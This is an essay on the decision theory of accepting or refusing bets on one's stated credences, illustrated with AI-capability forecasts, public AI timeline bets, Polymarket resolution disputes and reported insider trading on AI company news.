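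She would therefore buy at 70 cents, refuse at 60 and buy at 50. These choices make sense because cutting the price from 70 to 60 cents saves her 10 cents but drives away the sellers with good news, which costs her about 16. An observer who didn't know about the signals would probably call her confused or say she never meant what she said.

Morris showed that for any finite set of signals, there are priors that produce this kind of reversal. In his continuous example, sellers drop out gradually as the price falls. Real evidence can be discrete or continuous. If the colleague's company has run one decisive test, his evidence is closer to the two-signal case.

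### Spreads that people post themselves

In Morris's model, an outsider names the price. If you name your own buying and selling prices, you have another reason to leave a gap between them. Even if you would be indifferent to betting at 80 cents, you would rather buy at 75 and sell at 85.

Leamer (1986), in *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective Probabilities*, thought it unfair to make people name one price and then buy or sell at it. He proposed that scientific journals expect authors to post separate prices for buying and selling tickets on questions of interest that time would settle. Subscribers could trade at these prices until the author withdrew them, and the journal would hold the stakes. The scheme was meant to give authors an incentive to report "what they believe, but only what they believe". If the best prices moved closer together and towards 0 or 1, the profession could see that it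 was making progress.

Leamer called the scheme half-baked. He expected authors to choose their prices strategically, and he worried that at first the rich would influence prices more than the well informed. To start it off, he offered tickets on whether a journal would adopt the scheme by 1990. He would sell for 2 cents and buy for a thousandth of a cent. Readers could tell that he thought adoption very unlikely, but not whether his credence was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A spread protects the person who posts it partly by hiding this kind of detail.

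Bookmakers also protect themselves with spreads. Shin (1992), in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, studied bookmakers who compete on price while some of their customers have inside information. As Morris summarises the result, the spread is wider for unlikely outcomes because a bet on an outsider gives the bookmaker more information than a bet on a favourite. Suppose one bettor in ten knows which horse will win, and the others back each horse as often as it wins. A bet on a horse with a 5% chance should then raise the bookmaker's estimate to 14.5%, while a bet on a horse with an 80% chance should raise it only to 82%.

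The researcher gives only a 20% chance to the outcome her colleague is backing, so by this reasoning his offer should worry her more than if he were backing a favourite. But the pattern may depend on how ordinary bettors behave. Whelan (2025) found in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* that if ordinary bettors are right on average, a small share of insiders has little effect on the relative prices of favourites and outsiders.

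### Ellsberg's urns

Another explanation for spreads is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting when the probabilities are unknown. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked, though not under experimental conditions, didn't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred to draw from the known urn whichever colour they bet on. If these choices revealed their credences, their credences in red and in black would each be below 0.5 for the unknown urn, although one of the two colours must be drawn.

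Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that adding the same prize for yellow to both options shouldn't change anyone's preference. Some people, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, kept these preferences even after thinking them over.

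He defined ambiguity as a quality that depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information. He listed the results of research and development among the things likely to seem ambiguous, so the researcher's bet would probably count as ambiguous.

In a popular model of ambiguity aversion, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favourable one. If the researcher thinks any probability from 0.7 to 0.9 is reasonable, she will buy at 70 cents or less, sell at 90 cents or more, and refuse both sides in between. Unlike in Morris's model, her spread doesn't depend on who she is betting with. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't justify refusing her colleague's ticket at 50 cents, unless she thinks 0.5 is a reasonable probability too.

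### Suspicion as an explanation of Ellsberg's choices

Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, argued that the choices Ellsberg described are not a paradox if you think the person offering the bets might be acting strategically. If you think there is a 10% chance that the experimenter will somehow make you lose when you bet on the unknown urn, your chance of winning is 45% whichever colour you choose, compared with 50% from the known urn. The two 45% figures can add up to less than 100% because each is your chance of winning *given that you bet on that colour*. Ellsberg had noticed that people might suspect a rigged urn, but he mainly treated this as evidence about how many balls of each colour it contained.

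Morris agreed that if someone offered to sell you only a ticket on red from the unknown urn, you should infer that it probably contains few red balls. But if you really can choose either colour from either urn, you learn nothing from the offer about what is in them. Morris suggested that people who still avoid the unknown urn are overapplying the sensible rule that if someone asks for odds at which you would bet either way, "they are probably about to exploit you". On this account they are making a mistake, whereas Kadane's sceptic may be reasoning correctly.

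Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, defended a similar view. They cited an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of participants who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it. This suggests that many of the choices Ellsberg described are mistakes, but it doesn't show that suspicion causes them, since people who find probability difficult may avoid unknown urns for many reasons.

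They also argued that treating these choices as rational has absurd consequences. Suppose you can pay $3 in advance to receive $10 if the ball drawn from the three-colour urn is yellow. You then learn that it isn't yellow, and you must choose whether to win $10 on red or on black. If you had paid, you were in effect choosing at the start between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so with Ellsberg's preferences you would have planned to choose black. If you hadn't paid, you would have planned to choose red. A person who sticks to these plans chooses a colour based on whether they paid $3 that they can no longer get back. Nehring (2016) replied that if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties it causes over time may be real, and people may have to get used to them.

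Experimenters have tried to remove the grounds for suspicion. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, had participants determine each other's odds by choosing between two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley. They could then bet on a fair coin or on one of the symbols. The first experiment had 418 participants, and in 14 of its 16 sessions they showed a stronger preference for the ambiguous bets, which were those on the symbols. Participants also favoured the ambiguous bets in a second experiment, in which a computer drew from a virtual urn of symbols. But people tended to bet on the symbol they had chosen themselves, so they may have thought they could guess what others would choose. Chen acknowledged that a belief in better odds could have outweighed a small amount of ambiguity aversion.

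In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) used a mechanical device whose probabilities neither they nor the participants knew. According to Chen, most participants were still averse to ambiguity, at about the usual rate. Chen objected that participants had been told the purpose was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have encouraged them to avoid the bet. The result counts against Kadane's explanation, at least for people who believed what they were told about the device. It counts less against Morris's, since people could remain suspicious out of habit even when they no longer have a reason to be. This possibility also makes his explanation harder to test.

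### Bewley's objection

Bewley thought that mutual suspicion doesn't explain why people bet so little, because people are too fond of their own decisions. The laboratory trading games seem to support him. The students in Carrillo and Palfrey's experiment traded far more than they should have, because they gave too little thought to why the other person was willing to trade. If people overlook this in a game designed around it, they probably don't work out Morris's thresholds before refusing a bet with a friend.

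However, the economist Richard Zeckhauser, whom Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite, thinks investors are not cautious enough when the other side knows much more than they do, and too cautious when the other side is equally ignorant. A crude rule such as "avoid bets you don't understand" could produce both mistakes. An investor who follows it will avoid an unfamiliar market where nobody knows much, but will trade happily in a familiar one full of insiders. So Bewley's objection is good against the idea that people consciously reason as Morris's bettors do, but weaker against the idea that they follow a rule of thumb. Zeckhauser advises comparing your knowledge with the other side's, which may be enough even when neither of you can estimate the probability.

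### Morris's test

If a refusal counts as rational whenever the other person might know something, no refusal can disprove the explanation. Morris admitted that his appeal to hidden information might seem close to a tautology, and suggested a test. If explaining each of a person's refusals required a different piece of hidden information, that would be compelling evidence that the person is averse to ambiguity itself.

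In Ellsberg's example, someone might refuse to bet on red from the unknown urn because they suspect it has few red balls, and refuse to bet on black because they suspect it has few black balls. Both suspicions can't be true of the same urn, so hidden information doesn't justify avoiding both colours unless the experimenter can interfere after the choice.

The test is less useful when other people choose which side to take. The researcher can refuse to buy at 75 cents from one person and refuse to sell at 85 cents to another because she suspects that each approached her with evidence for their own side. Both refusals come from the same suspicion about people who propose bets, even though it attributes opposite evidence to the two of them.

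Bets against nature should make the two explanations easier to tell apart, because no opponent is trying to exploit the bettor. Bewley suggested that entrepreneurs are the people willing to bet when the probabilities are unknown, and part of an entrepreneur's bet is on whether a technology will work. But Morris pointed out that even here, other people's behaviour can be informative. If nobody else has started a similar project, perhaps others have looked into it and decided it wouldn't work.

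A cleaner test for the researcher would use a randomly drawn price and a friend who knows nothing about AI and agrees to take whichever side she leaves. If the price were 65 cents, she would expect to gain 15 cents by buying. If she still refused both sides, and had no other objection to betting, suspicion couldn't be the reason. Either she dislikes unknown probabilities, or her credence was never as definite as 0.8.

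## Bets whose terms the offerer has chosen

In Damon Runyon's short story "The Idyll of Miss Sarah Brown", a father who has no money to give his son gives him advice instead. He says that one day a man will show the son a new deck of cards with the seal unbroken and offer to bet him that the jack of spades can jump out of the deck and squirt cider in his ear. The father tells him not to take the bet, because he will end up with an earful of cider.

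Even if the son knows everything about playing cards, it won't help him, because hardly anyone would propose such a bet without having arranged to win it. So r in the earlier calculation, the chance that an uninformed person would make the offer, is practically zero.

The person who offers a bet often chooses its subject and its resolution terms, meaning the wording, deadline and judge that decide who has won. The researcher's colleague may therefore pick, from many possible questions, the one on which she is most wrong. He may also word the terms to his own advantage, or be able to influence the outcome or the judge. He could choose such a question in good faith, but slanting the terms or interfering with the result would be rigging the bet.

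### Choosing among many questions

Suppose the researcher has published her credences on ten questions about AI. Her error on each question is the difference between her credence and the one that all the available evidence would justify. Suppose also that her errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If someone picked a question at random, she would have no reason to think her credence was more likely to be too high than too low.

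A well-informed colleague reads all ten questions and offers to bet on the one where she most overestimates her own side. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so her expected error on that question is about 15 points. If her credence there is 80%, the ticket is worth about 65 cents.

The table shows how the expected error, in percentage points, grows with the number of questions. In the last column, the offerer can also choose which side of each question to take.

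| Questions he can choose from | He chooses the question | He chooses the question and the side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 10 | 15 | 19 |
| 30 | 20 | 23 |

He has done nothing underhand. He read what she wrote and challenged the part he thought most mistaken, as critics are supposed to do.

An error of 15 points still doesn't justify refusing a ticket at 50 cents. Her errors would need a standard deviation of about 20 points to cancel her expected gain of 30 cents. The colleague may also be no better informed than she is, with independent errors of the same size in his own credences. If he then picks the question on which he thinks she is most overconfident, their credences will differ by about 22 points on average, and half of that difference will be due to his error. A price midway between the two credences would then be fair to both.

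Auctions have a similar problem. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job, which economists call the winner's curse. Like Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, a careful bidder allows for this in the price, but Thaler (1988) warned that even people who understand the problem may adjust too little. Bazerman and Samuelson found in an experiment (*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*) that the curse is worse when the value is more uncertain and there are more bidders. In the researcher's case, these correspond to larger errors and more questions for the offerer to choose from.

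People can also do this to themselves when they choose among their own estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. With three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is smaller if the options differ in value, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. A 2007 correction showed that the shortfall shrinks more slowly than first calculated. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22.

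So the colleague doesn't solve the problem by offering ten bets and letting the researcher choose. If they are all equally good and she takes the one that looks best, she will overestimate its value by the same 15 points. But the statistician Andrew Gelman stressed in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse doesn't make the choice a bad one. The mistake is to believe the estimate, and she should still take the bet that looks best if it is worth more than its price after she allows for the error.

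To make that allowance, she has to guess how many questions her colleague considered. The number may be one if he replied to the only forecast she has ever made, but it could be dozens if he has read everything she has published in the past five years.

### Wording the terms

The researcher's credence is in a statement, but the ticket pays according to the resolution terms, which can differ from that statement. Suppose her colleague writes that he wins if any company *reports* that its system has completed a year-long scientific project without human help. If she thinks there is a 15% chance of such a report even if the capability doesn't arrive, because companies exaggerate, the ticket is worth at most 0.8 × 0.85 = 68 cents to her.

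She can protect herself from this by reading the terms, at least if she notices what they leave out. Runyon's young man grows up to be a gambler known as The Sky. After a baseball game, he asks what odds he can get that he can't throw a peanut from second base to home plate. A craps player who knows that peanuts are too light to travel that far stakes $600 against The Sky's $200. The Sky throws it easily, because he has brought a peanut filled with lead. The craps player had assumed the peanut would be an ordinary one, but the terms didn't require that.

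Terms can also favour one side even when nobody is playing a trick. Vasco Grilo, who thinks advanced AI is likely to take a long time, offered a bet to people who expect it soon. If a question about superintelligent AI on the forecasting site Metaculus resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, he would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation. If it hadn't resolved by then, the other person would pay him the same amount. If it resolved ambiguously, nobody would pay.

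Critics replied that the other side needed much more than superintelligence by 2028 to win. Metaculus would have to survive and keep the question open on the same terms. It would also have to recognise the superintelligence in time, and one critic imagined a system that existed in 2027 but nobody identified as superintelligent until 2030. The question measured the time since an earlier milestone, "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI), and another critic thought the definition of that milestone was so unclear that the question might never resolve properly. Finally, Grilo would have to be able to pay, and the winner would have to be able to use the money, after superintelligence arrived.

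Grilo answered the worry about payment by offering to move the deadline. Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence by the new date at 60%, and the chance that Grilo would then pay at 80%. Their expected gain is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake, or $800. But this assumes that Metaculus would recognise the superintelligence before the deadline. If the chance of that is only 80%, the probability that the question resolves in time falls to 48%, and they have an expected loss of $1,360 (0.48 × 0.8 − 0.52 = −0.136 of the stake).

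Grilo hadn't written the question, and he offered to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed the criteria and the two sides couldn't agree to continue, so there is no reason to suspect him of slanting the question. Someone who sincerely held a credence of 60% could lose money on average by accepting, so the arithmetic doesn't support his stated view that people were more likely turning him down because they didn't really believe in short timelines.

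The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on their terms together. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks:

- follow the plot of a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
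- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

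At these odds, Brundage needs a credence of about 91% to expect to come out ahead. That is demanding, because he loses if AI fails three tasks. If each task had an independent 80% chance of success, AI would manage eight or more only 68% of the time. Brundage would need a chance of about 89% per task to break even. The tasks aren't independent, since general progress would help with all of them, but the example shows how much the threshold matters. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and they advise readers not to infer anything about Marcus's from them. Each has also promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the bet only decides which charity gets it.

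Both men influenced the choice of questions, although all ten tasks came from essays by Marcus. They left out tasks that required physical action, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This removed some of the questions on which Brundage was most likely to be wrong.

Marcus and Brundage gave broad discretion to a panel of judges they would both agree on, because wording alone can't settle whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They should count a task if AI could do it at modest cost (about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work), even if nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage have already had to revise the terms. Obituaries must now match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that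 rely mainly on results already in formal libraries, and required the AI to translate all 20 papers in a test set correctly.

As of December 2026, the bet has just over a year to run, and there has been no ruling or concession. In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but AI has changed too much since then for that figure to be useful now. Marcus also predicted, in a forecast collected in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Requiring a single system is stricter than the bet, which rules out only ten completely separate systems and allows some tailoring to each task. Brundage could therefore win the bet even if counting each system's results separately would favor Marcus.

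### Posting an open offer

People who write their own terms can also write them badly. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu read a post that put more than a 30% chance on AI reaching extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. They thought this was strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen:

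- AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
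- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even money on a deadline of 1 January 2026. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, the taker had to stake $3 for every $1 they staked.

Some readers thought these terms didn't test the actual disagreement. At three to one, a taker needed to think it more than 75% likely that at least two of the seven milestones would happen by 2030. One reader broadly agreed with the original post but still wouldn't take the bet, since giving dangerous AI a 30% chance doesn't commit anyone to giving something weaker 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. He also pointed to the even-money version of the bet.

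Two people accepted. One had written the original post and since retracted it, but took the 2026 version at even money. By November 2022, Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the earlier deadline.

"No more than one of seven" was a riskier condition than it sounds. Even if each event had an independent chance of 25%, at least two would happen about 55% of the time. Barnett later called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines. He noted, for instance, that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a score of 80% wouldn't show great competence, and that AI was on course to pass 90% within a few years.

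He was also surprised that so few people wanted to bet against him, because anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen that the predictions were poor. An open offer can be taken by any reader who knows more than the person who posted it. With only two takers, one of whom Barnett and Besiroglu had set out to contradict, it is hard to say how much adverse selection took place. The small number of takers also weakens the earlier argument that other people have probably seen something wrong with an offer that is still open. This offer was good for the takers, but most readers left it alone, perhaps because there was so little money to win.

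### Influence over the outcome or the judge

Runyon's gambler, the Sky, is caught in the same way. He offers to bet $100 that he can catch a live rat with his bare hands in the cellar of Mindy's restaurant, where he has already put a tame one. Mindy, who hardly ever bets, surprises everyone by accepting. He knows about the tame rat and that one of his dishwashers has killed it. The Sky loses a bet he had rigged because Mindy knew more than he did.

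The researcher's colleague can't secretly create an AI capability to win the bet. If he works for an AI company, he may have some say in when it announces a result, but he is unlikely to change the timing to win $50. Whether she should worry about him influencing the outcome depends on how much he could gain and how much effort or risk it would involve.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Polymarket, a large prediction market. Once an event is over, anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, typically $750. The answer stands unless someone challenges it with an equal deposit, in which case holders of a digital token called UMA make the final decision by vote.

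In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "yes" as the answer, although there had been no qualifying agreement. Someone else challenged this, but the vote went to "yes", and people who had correctly bet "no" lost their money. According to a news headline that Liu and colleagues cite, Polymarket called the result an "unprecedented" attack by a large holder of UMA tokens.

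Liu and colleagues explain that once the true answer becomes clear, tickets on the other side cost almost nothing, so a person who controls the vote can profit by buying them, voting for the wrong answer and collecting $1 for each. The attack is unprofitable only if attackers stand to lose at least as much as they could gain. If winning the vote takes 65% of the tokens cast and the possible gain is $6.5 million, all the tokens cast must be worth at least $10 million, and the attackers must forfeit theirs. Liu and colleagues looked at about 3,000 disputed markets and found 24 in which all the tokens available to vote were worth too little to make an attack unprofitable. Even in the others, UMA has no independent way to penalise a majority that votes for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues proposed a second panel that could confiscate those voters' tokens and use them to compensate the losers.

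Most disputes seem to be much more ordinary. In 54% of the 3,323 past votes that Liu and colleagues classified, voters decided that it was too early to give an answer. Proposing an answer too early could easily be an honest mistake.

Their solution also assumes that each question has a correct answer, and they left ambiguous questions out of their analysis. One example they give is a 2025 market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Bettors disagreed about whether the clothes he had worn counted as a suit. If the wording of a question doesn't determine a correct answer, no voter can deserve a penalty for getting it wrong.

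Another of their examples concerns Strategy, a company that sold some bitcoin before a market's deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards. Traders sued Polymarket over its ruling that the answer was "no". The researcher's bet could have the same problem. If a company's system completes a year-long project in December 2028 and the company reveals it in March 2029, it isn't obvious who has won. She should settle this before she bets, especially if her colleague is likely to hear about such projects before she does.

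Terms can be ambiguous even when there is no opponent. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who graded ten of their own predictions about AI found one more ambiguous than they had assumed.

### When an objection to the terms is an excuse

Almost any wording leaves some room for doubt, so a person who never wants to bet can always object to the terms. The researcher gave her statement a credence of 80%, so she presumably had some idea of what would make it true or false, and she can tighten her colleague's wording if it is too loose. If he invites her to write the terms and she still won't say what she would accept, the wording is probably not why she is refusing. Her statement may also have been too vague to deserve such a precise credence.

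One of Grilo's critics met this standard. The critic thought the bet was a bad deal even for people with short timelines, and suggested that Grilo pay his $10,000 at the start and get it back with his winnings if superintelligence hadn't arrived by January 2029. The critic would not agree to winnings of another $10,000, but would start to consider the bet at about half that. Grilo replied that he had already made a similar bet with someone else.

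The critic who listed the extra conditions involving Metaculus proposed no alternative, but also hadn't claimed to expect superintelligence soon. Someone who has stated no belief on the question can point out a flaw in a bet without having to suggest a better one.

Writing good terms takes work. When readers complained about his bet, Barnett replied that concrete bets about AI timelines are very hard to devise and invited them to suggest others. He and Besiroglu had written a long table of criteria for a stake of $1,000. The researcher could reasonably decline to spend a day doing the same for a $50 ticket, but she could offer something that takes a minute, such as her original sentence and the name of a judge they both trust.

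Her counter-offer should also fit her objection. If she objects that her colleague chose the question on which she was most likely to be wrong, new wording won't help, and she should name a lower price, which would be 65 cents or less in the ten-question example. If she doubts the judge, she can suggest a different one. But if she has good reason to think that her colleague can bring about the outcome himself, like the man with the sealed deck, she can refuse without making a counter-offer.

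## What AI insiders and professional forecasters know that others do not

So far, the researcher has only imagined that her colleague might have seen secret test results, and λ, the share of informed people among those who might offer her a bet, has been a guess. There is now a fair amount of evidence about who bets on AI companies' secrets and on which questions.

### Bets on OpenAI's and Google's secrets

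In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Wired also cited data from the company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (pseudonymous betting accounts) as likely insider bets. Some were bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 or its video generator, Sora.

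The most striking group of bets came just before OpenAI launched a web browser in 2025. In the last 40 hours before the announcement, 13 wallets with no previous activity staked a total of $309,486 on the launch date. Such large stakes from new wallets, an average of almost $24,000 each, suggest that the bettors had inside information. But one person could have opened all 13 wallets, and the bets could have come from outsiders who had heard a leak. The dismissed employee may have had nothing to do with them.

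The evidence about GPT-5.2 is weaker. The Information reported in December 2025 that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. But The Information also reported that bettors staked nearly $10 million on the latest OpenAI model that week, and with so much money at stake, a few people were bound to pick the right date by luck.

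In the largest case, US prosecutors in May 2026 charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool and used it to bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million.

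These are allegations, and Spagnuolo is contesting the case. On 2 September 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss it, and no ruling had been publicly reported by early December. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes Wired, his lawyers don't outright deny that he used internal information. They argue that a bet on the year's most-searched person is not a financial instrument, that the US has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

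An FBI official said that Spagnuolo had abused "elevated access", but a Google spokesperson, in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), said that he had used a tool available to all employees. If Google is right, any employee could have known the answers. So the researcher can't rule out private information just because her colleague is junior or works outside the department that builds the models.

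### Whether insiders would risk a private bet

An insider now has more to lose than he did a few years ago. Besides the Google case, US prosecutors have charged a soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, with using secret information to bet on the operation that removed Nicolás Maduro from power in Venezuela. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 7 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

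The earlier calculation assumed that everyone who knew the researcher's statement was false would offer her a bet. With λ at 20% and r at 5%, an offer lowered her credence from 0.8 to 0.40. If fear of dismissal or prosecution keeps nine out of ten of those people from offering, an offer lowers it only to 0.73, and she should buy the ticket at 50 cents. An insider who wants to profit can do much better on Polymarket, where he can bet thousands of dollars under a false name, than by winning $50 from a colleague who knows where he works.

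However, the colleague may not think a friendly bet breaks his employer's rules, and he cannot forget what he has seen. If internal results have convinced him that the capability is close, his offer is evidence of those results even if he does not intend to exploit her.

### How common informed trading is

To look for a wider pattern, Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market on five signals:

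- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same wallet's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event it came
- how consistently the wallet backed one side

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 combinations. These won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and made about $143 million in what they call anomalous profit. That averages about $680 each, so most of the flagged bets were much smaller than the browser bets.

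This is good evidence that the flagged bettors were not all just lucky, but weak evidence about any one of them. Profit was one of the five signals, so the screen favoured winning bets. Mitts and Ofir also acknowledge that a flagged bet could be a coincidence, or part of a larger strategy that lost money elsewhere. They think $143 million is almost certainly too low, because they left out positions under $500 and could not detect insiders who deliberately kept their bets small. But the total also includes the winnings of skilled or lucky people who had no inside information, and nobody knows how much of it was theirs.

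Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck, using 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, explains their method:

1. Take all of an account's trades and keep the market, size, price and time of each one.
2. For each event, choose at random whether the account bought or sold, and work out its total profit.
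3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and call the account skilled if its real profit beats at least 95% of the random results.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. Some of these must have been lucky, since up to one in twenty accounts with no skill would pass a test like this. When they divided the events into two sets, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in the first set also looked skilled in the second, which is better evidence of skill. In published studies of mutual fund managers, only about 10% stay in the skilled group.

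The skilled accounts' trades also predicted later prices and final outcomes. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that the researchers attributed the market's accuracy to an "informed minority" rather than the wisdom of the crowd. One of them writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that in another of their studies, prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of company earnings results a day ahead, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Either better analysis or leaked information could explain that gap.

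Nechepurenko points out that the test for "informed" accounts can't distinguish a person who is good at pricing basketball bets from one who trades on classified information. The test also covers only accounts that bet on at least ten events, so it misses an insider who bets once and disappears. To find such people, Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate screen for new accounts that bet heavily on a single event and then went quiet. It flagged 1,950 accounts, or about one in 900. One of these had made exactly the profit that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke, but nobody has measured how many of the others are false alarms.

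If the researcher's colleague boasts about how much he has made on Polymarket, his account could easily be among the 29% of accounts that made money without passing the test for skill. Those accounts took about 69% of all the gains. A record of being right on many separate events would be much better evidence of skill, but she could infer almost nothing from it about whether he has inside information on this particular bet.

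### Measuring leaks from prices

Another method looks for leaks in a market's price instead of in the accounts that trade there. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines an information leakage score as

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

Suppose a ticket opens at 20 cents, costs 60 cents just before the news breaks, and pays $1. The score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so half of the price change came before the news. But a high score doesn't prove there was a leak, because people can also move the price by reasoning well from public evidence.

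The score was hard to use. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) started with 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory questions, where insiders seemed most likely. Only 88 of them produced a score, and only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. Nechepurenko also tried the method on 32 markets from publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading. It produced a score for just one, on the approval of a Bitcoin fund, and that score was 0.012, or almost no leakage. Fourteen of the others were worded too ambiguously to determine exactly when the event had happened.

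So seeing no sign of insiders in a market is poor evidence that there were none. Of the documented cases, 87.5% involved questions about whether something would happen by a given date, as the researcher's bet does. In the best-known cases, people who knew the timing bought cheap contracts on the event happening, and they won money from people who, like her, had bet that it wouldn't happen in time.

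### Secrets about what AI can do

Insiders have an advantage when a few people decide the outcome in private. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long shots won 52% of the time in military markets. Long shots are bets priced as unlikely to win, so if the prices were accurate, they would win much less than half the time. Companies choose launch dates in much the same way as governments choose dates for military operations, with a few people deciding in private.

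Insiders can have an advantage in bets about AI capabilities, even though nobody can simply decide that a system will have one, because the company that runs a test learns the result first. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Much of theoretical computer science relied on it. OpenAI released a refutation produced by its AI on 26 October 2026. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026), one of Anthropic's internal models had already found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

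Suppose that on 20 October a computer scientist said she was 95% sure that no AI would refute the hypothesis that year. An Anthropic employee who had seen the algorithm could have sold her a ticket on that statement for 50 or even 90 cents, knowing that it was almost certainly worthless. There is no sign that anyone did this, but her knowledge of the field would not have protected her, because everything in the published literature supported her view. So even if the researcher designed the leading tests of the capability, she can safely set λ close to zero only if her colleague has no access to unpublished results.

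An insider who waits for a sceptic to say something bettable may miss the chance if the secret lasts only ten days, but some secrets probably last longer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relays an Axios report that employees of both companies fear their most advanced internal models are too powerful to release safely. If a company holds a model back for six months, its staff may know what it can do six months before outsiders do.

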